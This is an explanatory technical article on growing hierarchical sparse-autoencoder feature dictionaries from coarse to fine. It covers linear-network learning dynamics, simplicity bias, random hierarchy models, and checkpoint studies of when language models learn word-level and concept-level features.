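# Growing hierarchical feature dictionaries from coarse to fine during training

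## What does growing a feature dictionary from coarse to fine mean?

A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions that describes what a neural network represents. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, use these dictionaries to turn a network's internal numbers into concepts that people recognise, such as "punctuation mark" or "text in French". Growing a dictionary from coarse to fine means starting with a few entries for general concepts and adding entries for more specific ones as training goes on, so "punctuation mark" would come before "comma". Researchers usually fix the size of the dictionary in advance instead and train all of its entries together.

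### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer it produces a vector of numbers, the activation, and a language model produces one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Dictionary methods rest on the hypothesis that properties of the input correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Interpretability researchers call a property that the network represents a feature. On this view an activation $x$ is a weighted sum of feature directions,

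$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is the strength with which the feature is present. "Mentions a dog" might have one direction and "is written in French" another.

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition and is surveyed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature in the same plane must overlap with at least one of them. When few features are present at once, the overlap causes only occasional interference. Shi and colleagues also describe a case that does not fit the hypothesis, a curved representation in a model that was counting, which a dictionary splits into many separate directions.

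Nobody has the list of directions for a trained network, so researchers estimate it. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic version as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

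The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, with one number for each dictionary entry, or latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a latent fires on an input when its number in $z$ is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets.

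Shi and colleagues distinguish between "latent" and "feature" because their method is meant to establish a match between the two. A dictionary with 30 million latents does not show that the network has 30 million features, since many latents may overlap.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most of those values to zero. Without some sparsity constraint, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every input, which would be no easier to interpret than the activation itself.

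The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose that a latent with a direction of length 1 ought to have the value 3 on some input. Its share of the loss is $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, training settles on 2.5 and accepts a worse reconstruction in exchange for a lower penalty. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a different rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

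$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})).$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

In a toy dictionary of six latents, the encoder computes these values for the word "corgi" before applying ReLU or TopK: animal 3.0, dog 1.5, corgi 0.9, French 0.2, punctuation −0.3 and comma −1.0. ReLU leaves the first four latents active, with an L1 norm of 5.6. TopK with $k = 3$ keeps animal, dog and corgi and removes the stray French activation.

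Dictionary size is the number of latents, here six. L0 is the average number active per input. If the ReLU version has four latents active on "corgi", two on a comma and three on the French word for dog, its L0 is 9/3 = 3. The TopK version has the same L0, but it activates three latents on every input, including the comma, which needs only two. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called BatchTopK for its main experiments. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so the count can vary between inputs while the average stays fixed.

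Dictionary size and L0 are separate settings, so doubling the toy dictionary to twelve latents could leave L0 at 3. In practice, size is much larger than L0. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 activations with $k$ between 32 and 512, and their largest dictionary had 16 million latents.

A low loss is weak evidence that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a direction for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would have no structure. The loss also doesn't put the latents in any order. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of a dictionary's columns is arbitrary, because shuffling the latents together with their values leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Arranging the latents from general to specific therefore requires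 something other than this loss.

### Hierarchies, trees, forests and graphs

In this setting, a hierarchy is a set of relations between general features, called parents, and more specific ones, called children. "Punctuation mark" is a parent of "comma" because every comma is a punctuation mark, while many punctuation marks are not commas.

Likewise, a parent latent fires whenever its child latent does. Researchers measure this as activation coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires. If a comma latent fires on 1,000 tokens and a punctuation latent fires on 2,500 tokens that include all of those, the coverage is 1.0. The comma latent fires on only 0.4 of the punctuation latent's tokens, and this asymmetry makes the punctuation latent the parent and the comma latent the child. Synthetic test data often have this rule built in. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the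 Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), for example, uses a generator that activates a child feature only when its parent is active.

A latent that fires on nearly every input covers nearly every other latent, so high coverage alone does not prove that two latents are related in meaning. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example from a trained dictionary in which a supposed child had a coverage of 0.98 but represented a completely different concept from its parent.

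Hierarchies differ in how many roots they can have and how many parents each feature can have. A tree has one root, and every other feature has exactly one parent. A forest is a collection of separate trees, so it can have several roots, but each feature still has at most one parent. In the kind of graph used here, a feature can have any number of parents, including none, as long as following the links from a feature never leads back to it.

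An ordinary concept can have more than one parent. "Police dog" falls under both "dog" and "police", but a tree allows only one of them. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to SAEs that assign each child a single parent, and proposes a method that selects a set of parents for each latent. The argument is persuasive as a point about concepts, but a graph allows many more links than a tree, which makes it easier to mistake latents that merely tend to fire together for parent and child.

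Some dictionaries sort latents into levels, with general latents in one block and specific latents in a later one, but don't specify which specific latent belongs under which general one. Shen and colleagues describe such designs as modelling hierarchy across dictionary scales rather than relations between individual features. For example, such a dictionary may put "punctuation mark" and "dog" in its coarse block and "comma" and "corgi" in its fine block, but someone still has to work out which ones belong together.

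### Three processes called "coarse to fine"

The phrase can describe the order in which a network learns. A network trained to recognise animals might separate mammals from birds early in training and dogs from cats much later. Researchers call this pattern progressive differentiation. It concerns the training of the network under study and could occur even if nobody built a dictionary for that network.

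Growing a dictionary from coarse to fine can also mean imposing an order on a dictionary of fixed size. All the latents train together from the start, but the loss treats some differently from others. In a nested dictionary, for example, the first latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, which favours general concepts in those positions. "Coarse" and "fine" then refer to positions in the finished dictionary, and the coarse latents need not be learned before the fine ones.

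In real growth, the dictionary begins small, and the method adds latents or another level of a tree at certain points in training, called growth steps. The method of Shen and colleagues includes this kind of growth. Starting from an existing dictionary, it infers the parents of each latent and then examines the residual, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, on inputs where a child and all of its parents fire. If the residual consistently points in the same direction, something is missing from the dictionary. The method reuses an existing latent if one matches that direction and otherwise trains a new one, then infers all the parents again. The remaining error determines where new latents go, and no rule requires general concepts to come first. Growth and coarse-to-fine order are therefore separate properties, and a method that aims for both has to be designed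 to produce each of them.

Progressive differentiation is part of the network's training, whereas imposed order and growth are part of the dictionary's training. Researchers normally fit an SAE to the activations of a network that has already been trained. Those activations carry coarse and fine distinctions together, with no record of which the network learned first. So a finding that networks learn "animal" before "corgi" would not show that an SAE learns them in that order, or that it should. The finding might still be a useful hint if the same property of the data makes broad distinctions easier to learn in both cases, but that would need a separate argument.

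### Reasons for growing a dictionary

One attraction is that a single dictionary can work at several levels of detail. A researcher might need the general concept of punctuation for one analysis and the comma in particular for another. Dictionaries tend to move from general to specific concepts as they get larger, so the recommended practice, as Bussmann and colleagues explain, has been to train SAEs of several sizes and evaluate each. This requires extra training and evaluation, and it leaves the researcher with several unconnected lists of concepts.

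Larger dictionaries can also lose general concepts. Because an SAE is trained to activate few latents at a time, a large one may replace its punctuation latent with separate latents for commas and full stops (feature splitting), or keep the general latent but have it fail to activate in cases that specific latents now cover (feature absorption). Learning the general latents before adding specific ones may prevent this, provided that the small initial dictionary learns clean general concepts and later training doesn't alter them.

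The remaining reason to grow a dictionary is that it may save compute. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge rises roughly as the 0.65th power of dictionary size, so a dictionary twice as large needs about 1.6 times as many tokens. Doubling the dictionary also doubles the encoder's computation per token, because the encoder computes a value for every latent, so its total computation roughly triples. A dictionary trained at half its final size for the first half of its tokens would save a quarter of the encoder's computation, provided that it needed no extra tokens to reach the same quality.

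Large dictionaries can also waste capacity on dead latents, which have stopped firing and so get almost no training signal. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. Starting with a small dictionary might reduce this waste, but they found an easier remedy. They set the encoder's initial weights to match the decoder's and added a loss term that trains dead latents on the residual. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. A grown dictionary should therefore be compared with SAEs that already use these measures.

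A hierarchy need not add much computation. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE whose top-level latents have groups of sub-latents beneath them. With the settings used in the experiments, the hierarchy required exactly as much computation as the extra loss term that standard SAEs use against dead latents, and training took slightly less time. That SAE has a fixed size, so the experiments did not test whether adding latents late saves computation.

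Nested dictionaries of fixed size already aim to capture several levels of detail and preserve general concepts. Bussmann and colleagues report that nesting modestly increases training time. The case for growing a dictionary therefore depends heavily on reducing training time, and also on the convenience of not having to choose the final size in advance.

Large laboratories also now give dictionary methods somewhat less priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from the long-term aim of decomposing networks into interpretable components towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. There are now alternatives to dictionaries as well. Fraser-Taliente,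 Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations directly into text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that a model's own neurons, without a dictionary, steer its behaviour about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

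## Why would a network learn coarse distinctions before fine ones?

Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The distinction between animals and plants affects many more predictions than the distinction between canaries and salmon, so we would expect a network to learn the broader one sooner. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked this out exactly for a very simple network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their question came from developmental psychology, since children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones.

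### A linear network with two layers

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. The input $x$ has one entry per item, with a 1 for the current item and zeros elsewhere. The first weight matrix turns $x$ into hidden activity $h = W_1 x$, and the second turns $h$ into the prediction $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. The network has no ReLU or other nonlinearity, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but having two changes how the network learns.

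Training reduces the squared error between $\hat{y}$ and the true properties $y$. If the learning rate is small, the weights change on average according to

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma^{x}\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma^{x}\right) W_1^\top .$$

Here $\Sigma^{yx}$ is the input-output correlation matrix, whose entries show how strongly each item goes with each property. $\Sigma^{x}$ is the correlation matrix of the inputs, and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The bracket contains the structure in the data that the network does not yet reproduce. Each weight matrix multiplies the other's update, so learning starts slowly when both are small.

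The singular value decomposition splits the correlation matrix into separate pieces, or modes:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha\top}.$$

Each mode pairs a pattern over items, $v^\alpha$, with a pattern over properties, $u^\alpha$. For example, a mode's item pattern might be positive for animals and negative for plants, and its property pattern positive for "can move" and negative for "has roots". The singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the data the mode explains.

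Saxe and colleagues assume that $\Sigma^{x}$ is the identity matrix and that the initial weights are small and random. The modes then hardly affect one another. If a mode has strength $c$ in the first layer and $d$ in the second, the equations reduce to

$$\tau \frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau \frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd).$$

Small initial weights also make $c$ and $d$ roughly equal, so the overall strength $a = cd$ follows

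$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}},$$

where $a_0$ is the initial strength. This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is proportional to $a$ at first, so for a long time almost nothing happens. The mode then strengthens quickly and levels off at $s$. Going from $a_0$ to within $a_0$ of the final value takes about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{a_0}.$$

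The logarithm differs little between modes, so the learning time falls roughly as $1/s$.

In a network with a single weight matrix, by contrast, each mode follows $\tau\, db/dt = s - b$. Starting from zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at $t = 0.69\tau$, whatever the value of $s$. Hierarchical data alone therefore don't produce an order of learning. They make some modes stronger than others, and the second layer makes the network learn the stronger modes first.

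### A four-item example

The smallest simulation by Saxe and colleagues has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property. The animals share "can move", the plants share "has roots", and each item has one property of its own, such as "can fly" for the canary. With one row for each item and one column for each property, the data are

$$O = \begin{bmatrix} 1&1&0&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0&1&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0&0&1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad O\,O^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 3&2&1&1\\ 2&3&1&1\\ 1&1&3&2\\ 1&1&2&3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

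The matrix on the right counts the properties that two items have in common: 3 for an item with itself, 2 within a pair and 1 across pairs. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of $O$. For the pattern that is equal on all items, the eigenvalue is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and for one item against its partner it is 3 − 2 = 1. The times below use $\tau = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.0001$, as in the simulation. (The simulation also multiplies the whole matrix by a constant, which speeds up every mode without changing the order.)

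| Mode | Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Animal or plant | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3 | 1.73 | 2.82 |
| Canary or salmon | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4.61 |
| Oak or rose | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 4.61 |

At time 3.5 the shared mode is complete, the animal–plant mode has 91% of its final strength, and the two item modes have only 10%. The network can tell an animal from a plant but can barely tell a canary from a salmon. After learning only the shared mode, it predicts a value of 0.25 for "can fly" for every item, the average over all four. After the animal–plant mode, the value is 0.5 for both animals and 0 for both plants. Only the canary–salmon mode brings it to 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon. The network's prediction that salmon can fly therefore rises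 before it falls, although no example supports it. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children saying that worms have bones.

The result extends to larger trees. The eigenvalue for a category is a member's total similarity to its own category minus its total similarity to a sibling category. For animals this is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3. Saxe and colleagues show that in a regular tree where similarity always falls with distance, broader distinctions have larger singular values. When branching is large, learning time grows roughly as the square root of the number of groups at a level. If every group splits into nine and similarity rises by equal steps, each level takes about three times as long to learn as the level above it.

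### When fine distinctions come first

A single strong property can reverse the order. Suppose the network must also predict a body-temperature property with the value +2 for the canary, −2 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. The similarity of the canary to itself rises from 3 to 7, while its similarity to the salmon falls from 2 to −2. The canary–salmon eigenvalue becomes 7 − (−2) = 9, and the others stay the same. The corresponding singular value is 3, so the network now learns this fine distinction first.

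This effect depends on sibling categories having opposite properties. Strengthening every item's own property would not produce it. If those properties had the value $g$ instead of 1, the item eigenvalues would be $g^2$, but the animal–plant eigenvalue would be $g^2 + 2$, because animals and plants differ in those properties too. Saxe and colleagues offer opposite properties among siblings as a possible reason why people often find middle-level categories such as "bird" easier to learn and name than "animal" or "robin".

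The order of learning also depends on frequency, which the assumption about $\Sigma^{x}$ leaves out by giving all items equal weight. Suppose the canary and the salmon each make up 45% of the examples, and the oak and the rose 5% each. On the same scale as before, the singular values that govern early growth become about 4.0 for what the animals share, 1.8 for canary against salmon, 0.4 for what the plants share and 0.2 for oak against rose. The network then separates canaries from salmon well before it learns that plants have roots. Such imbalances are common in text, where commas appear far more often than many broader features, such as legal language.

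The initial weights can also change the order. If the canary–salmon mode started at 0.0036 instead of 0.0001, it would reach half strength at the same time as the animal–plant mode, even though 0.0036 is less than half a percent of its final strength. Saxe and colleagues therefore limit their solution to networks that start with almost no knowledge, so it does not cover a network that continues from earlier training.

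The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may be the most important condition for current models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that gives each update the same size in every direction. Some current models, including DeepSeek-V4, are trained with Muon. In the two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon makes $c$ and $d$ grow at a constant rate, so $a = cd$ grows as $t^2$ and a mode finishes at a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. In the four-item example, the item modes would finish at time 1, the animal–plant mode at 1.32 and the shared mode at 1.63. The network learns all the distinctions at the same speed, and it finishes the fine ones first because their values of $s$ are smaller.

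Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a nonlinear network. They used images of handwritten digits in which the position of one bright pixel also indicated the correct label. The network began to use the pixel early in training with Muon, but relied on the handwriting alone for much longer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch.

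The other large assumption is that the network is linear. Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which a nonlinear network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. This closely resembles their linear solution, but it doesn't prove that nonlinear networks in general learn in this order, and whether large models do has to be measured.

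The modes need not form a tree. When Saxe and colleagues added one property shared by the canary and the rose, such as bright colouring, the two broadest modes stayed much the same. The finest modes changed to group the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though the salmon's own properties had not changed.

### Simplicity bias

Theories of simplicity bias, which start from the functions a network computes rather than from categories in the data, hold that networks fit simple functions first and move to more complex ones only as far as the data require. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) gives linear networks with small initial weights as an example, because they learn the most relevant directions first. In the four-item case, the network learns one mode at a time. Between modes, the gradient is almost zero, because the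 learned modes have converged and the others have barely grown. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, after the flat regions of the loss that the weights pass near. According to the review, nobody has fully established its connection to how parts of realistic transformers specialise.

"Simple" has several meanings in this literature. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), a simple function is a linear classifier. Its experiments compared a network with a linear classifier throughout training, and the linear classifier accounted for most of the network's early performance. This phase lasted until the network had learned a nearly optimal linear classifier. The network then learned more complex functions while keeping what it had learned early on. The 2022 paper instead looks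 at the inputs, and finds that networks use increasingly high-order statistics of them as training progresses. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), a network is simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input.

Some of these accounts don't concern the order of learning. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work in which researchers chose a network's weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data perfectly. The functions that turned up often were also the ones SGD tended to find. This suggests that some of the bias comes from the architecture, before training begins.

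Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the bias by the amount of training data. They treat learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the information needed to correct its errors. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 bits of error per example, while a complex rule takes 110 bits and leaves 0.1. The complex rule saves 0.1 bits per example, so it takes 1,000 examples to offset its extra 100 bits. On partly synthetic data, networks used features in the order that this theory predicts.

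A network may also never learn the complex features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features left the networks' classification score at 1.00, while scrambling the simplest one reduced it to about 0.5, the level of guessing. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, every mode removes error that no other mode can, so the network eventually learns them all. But if a network only has to label images as animal or plant, learning to tell canaries from salmon needn't reduce its error.

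Simplicity bias is weak support for coarse-to-fine learning, because a general category isn't necessarily simple to compute. A network might recognise flamingos, a very specific category, from pink pixels alone, while separating animals from plants may require a much more complex function.

### Local structure before global structure

The random hierarchy model generates artificial data made of parts within parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study how many examples a deep network needs to learn such data. A class label expands into a string of $b$ high-level symbols, each of those expands into $b$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. The last strings form the input. Similarly, a face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, which each consist of edges. Every symbol has $m$ possible expansions, called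 synonyms, and no two symbols share an expansion.

A network can classify these inputs efficiently if it learns which strings are synonyms. It can learn this from correlations, because synonyms occur equally often with any given class. With too few examples, random variation in the counts hides the pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that it becomes visible at about $C m^L$ examples, where $C$ is the number of classes. With eight classes, eight synonyms, three levels and $b = 2$, this is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs. Deep networks needed about as many examples as the formula predicts, while two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs. However, the deep networks learned the synonyms at all levels at the same training-set size, so they showed no order of learning.

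An order appears when the task is to predict the next token, as Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, show. Neighbouring tokens often come from the same low-level symbol, so they correlate strongly. Tokens further apart have a common ancestor higher in the tree, and each additional level makes the correlation weaker by a factor of $m$. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so each level requires $m^2$ times as much data as the one below it. With $n$ symbols in each vocabulary, the threshold for level $\ell$ is

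$$P_\ell = \frac{n\, m^{2\ell - 1}}{1 - m/n^{\,b-1}}.$$

For $n = 32$, $m = 8$ and $b = 2$, the network needs about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples to use the previous one, three and seven tokens respectively. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on such data, the loss fell in steps near these dataset sizes. They conjecture that a similar relation holds for real text, and their tests on Shakespeare and Wikipedia support it.

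These thresholds refer to the amount of data rather than the stage of training. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on the same kind of hierarchy. The models learned the local rules from the fewest examples, and needed about $m^{\ell+1}$ examples to learn the rules at level $\ell$. They also learned the rules in this order within a single training run that used fresh examples at every step.

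The theory behind this order is less complete than that of Saxe and colleagues. Cagnetta and Wyart don't prove that gradient descent follows the strategy behind their thresholds. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove that a deep convolutional network can learn the classification task efficiently, with roughly the predicted number of examples. But they train the network one layer at a time from the bottom up. This procedure imposes the order, so the proof doesn't explain why a network would learn in that order when all its layers train together.

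### What "coarse" means in each theory

Both theories predict that a network learns the strongest correlations first. For the linear network, those belong to broad categories, so it starts at the root of its tree and works down to the leaves. In the random hierarchy model, they belong to neighbouring tokens, so networks trained to predict tokens or generate data start at the leaves and work up. The two orders are compatible because the links in the trees have different meanings. In the tree of Saxe and colleagues, a canary is a kind of animal, and "coarse" means that a category covers many items. In the random hierarchy model, an eye is part of a face, and "coarse" means that a structure covers a large stretch of the input.

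A language model could therefore follow both orders at once. It might learn that a word is a noun before learning that it names a bird, and learn to form short phrases before coherent paragraphs. The random hierarchy model also contains some general categories that cover several specific cases, because each hidden symbol stands for a group of synonymous strings. Learning the symbol means learning to treat those strings alike.

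The theory of Saxe and colleagues is more relevant to feature dictionaries, because a child feature in a dictionary is also a kind of its parent rather than a part of it. However, the theory's modes differ from SAE latents. One mode separates animals from plants by its sign, whereas a latent that can only be zero or positive would represent only "animal" or only "plant". The shared mode adds the same vector to every activation, so an SAE could represent it with its constant offset instead of a latent.

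The linear network also suggests why a dictionary might find coarse concepts first, even though it is trained only on the finished activations. In the solution of Saxe and colleagues, item $i$ has the hidden value $\sqrt{a_\alpha}\, v_i^\alpha$ along mode $\alpha$. After training, the squared values along each mode therefore sum to its singular value, which is 1.73 for animal against plant and 1 for the distinction within each pair of items. If the offset captures the shared mode, a dictionary limited to one direction would reduce its squared error most by representing the animal–plant distinction, which accounts for 46% of the remaining sum of squares. The problem is different for an SAE with many latents and a sparsity constraint, which can lower its loss by giving each item its own latent.

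## Do vision and language models learn in that order?

The linear network of Saxe and colleagues learns broad distinctions first because they explain more of the data. To find out whether larger networks do the same, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved during training. Image classifiers appear to separate broad groups of classes before narrow ones. In language models, broad word categories also form very early. However, researchers who fit dictionaries to successive checkpoints mostly find that latents for single words appear before latents for general concepts.

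### Errors between and within groups of images

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, studied networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They recorded how often a network mistook each class for each other class in a matrix, and ordered the classes by similarity so that mistakes between related classes formed blocks. In fully trained networks, two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artifacts, contained more than 98% of the mistakes. If the two groups were equally large, random mistakes would stay within a group only about half the time.

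Alsallakh and colleagues compared the mistakes of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after the first, second and last epochs (passes through the training images). The large blocks were already visible after one epoch. In the second epoch, the two groups separated further and smaller groups appeared inside them. By the last epoch, most mistakes were between classes in the same narrow group.

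The blocks of mistakes show that when the network gets the class wrong, it still tends to get the group right. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because even random guessing picks the right half of the classes more often than the right class. The comparison covers only three epochs of one network, though, so it shows the order of learning but not the precise timing.

This result also helps interpret the earlier finding that a linear classifier accounts for most of a network's early performance. That finding concerns simple functions, which need not correspond to broad categories. But linear classifiers that Alsallakh and colleagues trained on the outputs of AlexNet's early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the whole network did, so the broad distinctions were also easy ones, at least for these images.

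Alsallakh and colleagues then added branches to AlexNet that trained its earlier layers to sort images into broad groups, starting with three groups at the first layer. The network's error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. All the layers trained together, so the improvement shows that group labels helped, but not that a network should learn the groups first.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with networks trained on as few as eight broad ones. The network with eight classes matched human judgements of similarity better in every category of object, including animals, food and tools. The experiment doesn't test the order of learning, because each network's labels stayed the same throughout training.

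### Following latents with a crosscoder

Language models have no fixed list of classes to confuse, so most researchers look at their internal features instead. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint creates a matching problem, since latent 4,000 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 4,000 in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, define it as

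$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\, a^{t}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{t}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{t} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{t}.$$

Here $a^t(x)$ is the activation that checkpoint $t$ produces for token $x$. The encoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one set of latent values $f(x)$, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which turns those shared values back into that checkpoint's activation.

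A latent therefore has a separate decoder direction for every checkpoint, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present. If the network does not yet represent a feature, adding the latent would increase both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, so training shortens the latent's direction at that checkpoint. If a latent for plural nouns has lengths of 0.02, 0.05, 0.9 and 1.0 at steps 0, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, the network must have begun to represent plurals between steps 512 and 2,000. To check this interpretation, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent fires. The classifiers' errors fell as the decoder length rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

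Ge and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints. Training lasts 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. They used 32 checkpoints of the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and dictionaries of up to 98,304 latents. Some latents were present in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at very different times. Once formed, most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

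Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how common each token is overall (unigram frequencies) and how common it is after the preceding token (bigram frequencies). Their loss in this period came close to the lowest a model could reach with those statistics alone.

Learning unigram frequencies fits the coarse-to-fine account well. A model that has learned only these frequencies makes the same prediction in every context, much as the linear network first predicts the average over all items. Bigrams are harder to fit into that account because they divide contexts by their last token, which gives about 50,000 narrow cases. A model might learn those cases in broad groups, such as all contexts ending in a noun, but an overall measure of fit to bigram frequencies can't show whether it does.

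Ge and colleagues also asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to rate the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a latent for a single word, a 2 meant one for synonyms or words of one class, and a 5 meant one that covers varied contexts with a common theme. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing. If anything, the correlation suggests that broader latents come later.

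Other differences in timing have little to do with how general a feature is. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research found that the induction mechanism depends on the previous-token mechanism, which would explain this order.

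### Single words before concepts

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) solved the matching problem differently. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous one. A latent can then keep its place in the dictionary as its meaning changes. Each later SAE also needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

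Xu and colleagues distinguished token-level latents, which fire mostly on one token, such as "century", from concept-level latents, which fire on several tokens with related meanings. To measure how well a feature had formed, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated its latent most strongly at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they calculated the average similarity between the activations for those 25 tokens and subtracted the average similarity between the activations for random tokens. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, token-level features typically scored highly from the beginning, while concept-level features started lower and rose gradually.

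Part of this difference doesn't depend on learning, because even an untrained network converts every occurrence of "century" into the same initial vector, which makes the 25 activations similar. The activations for 25 different words for related things don't have this similarity until the network learns what the words have in common.

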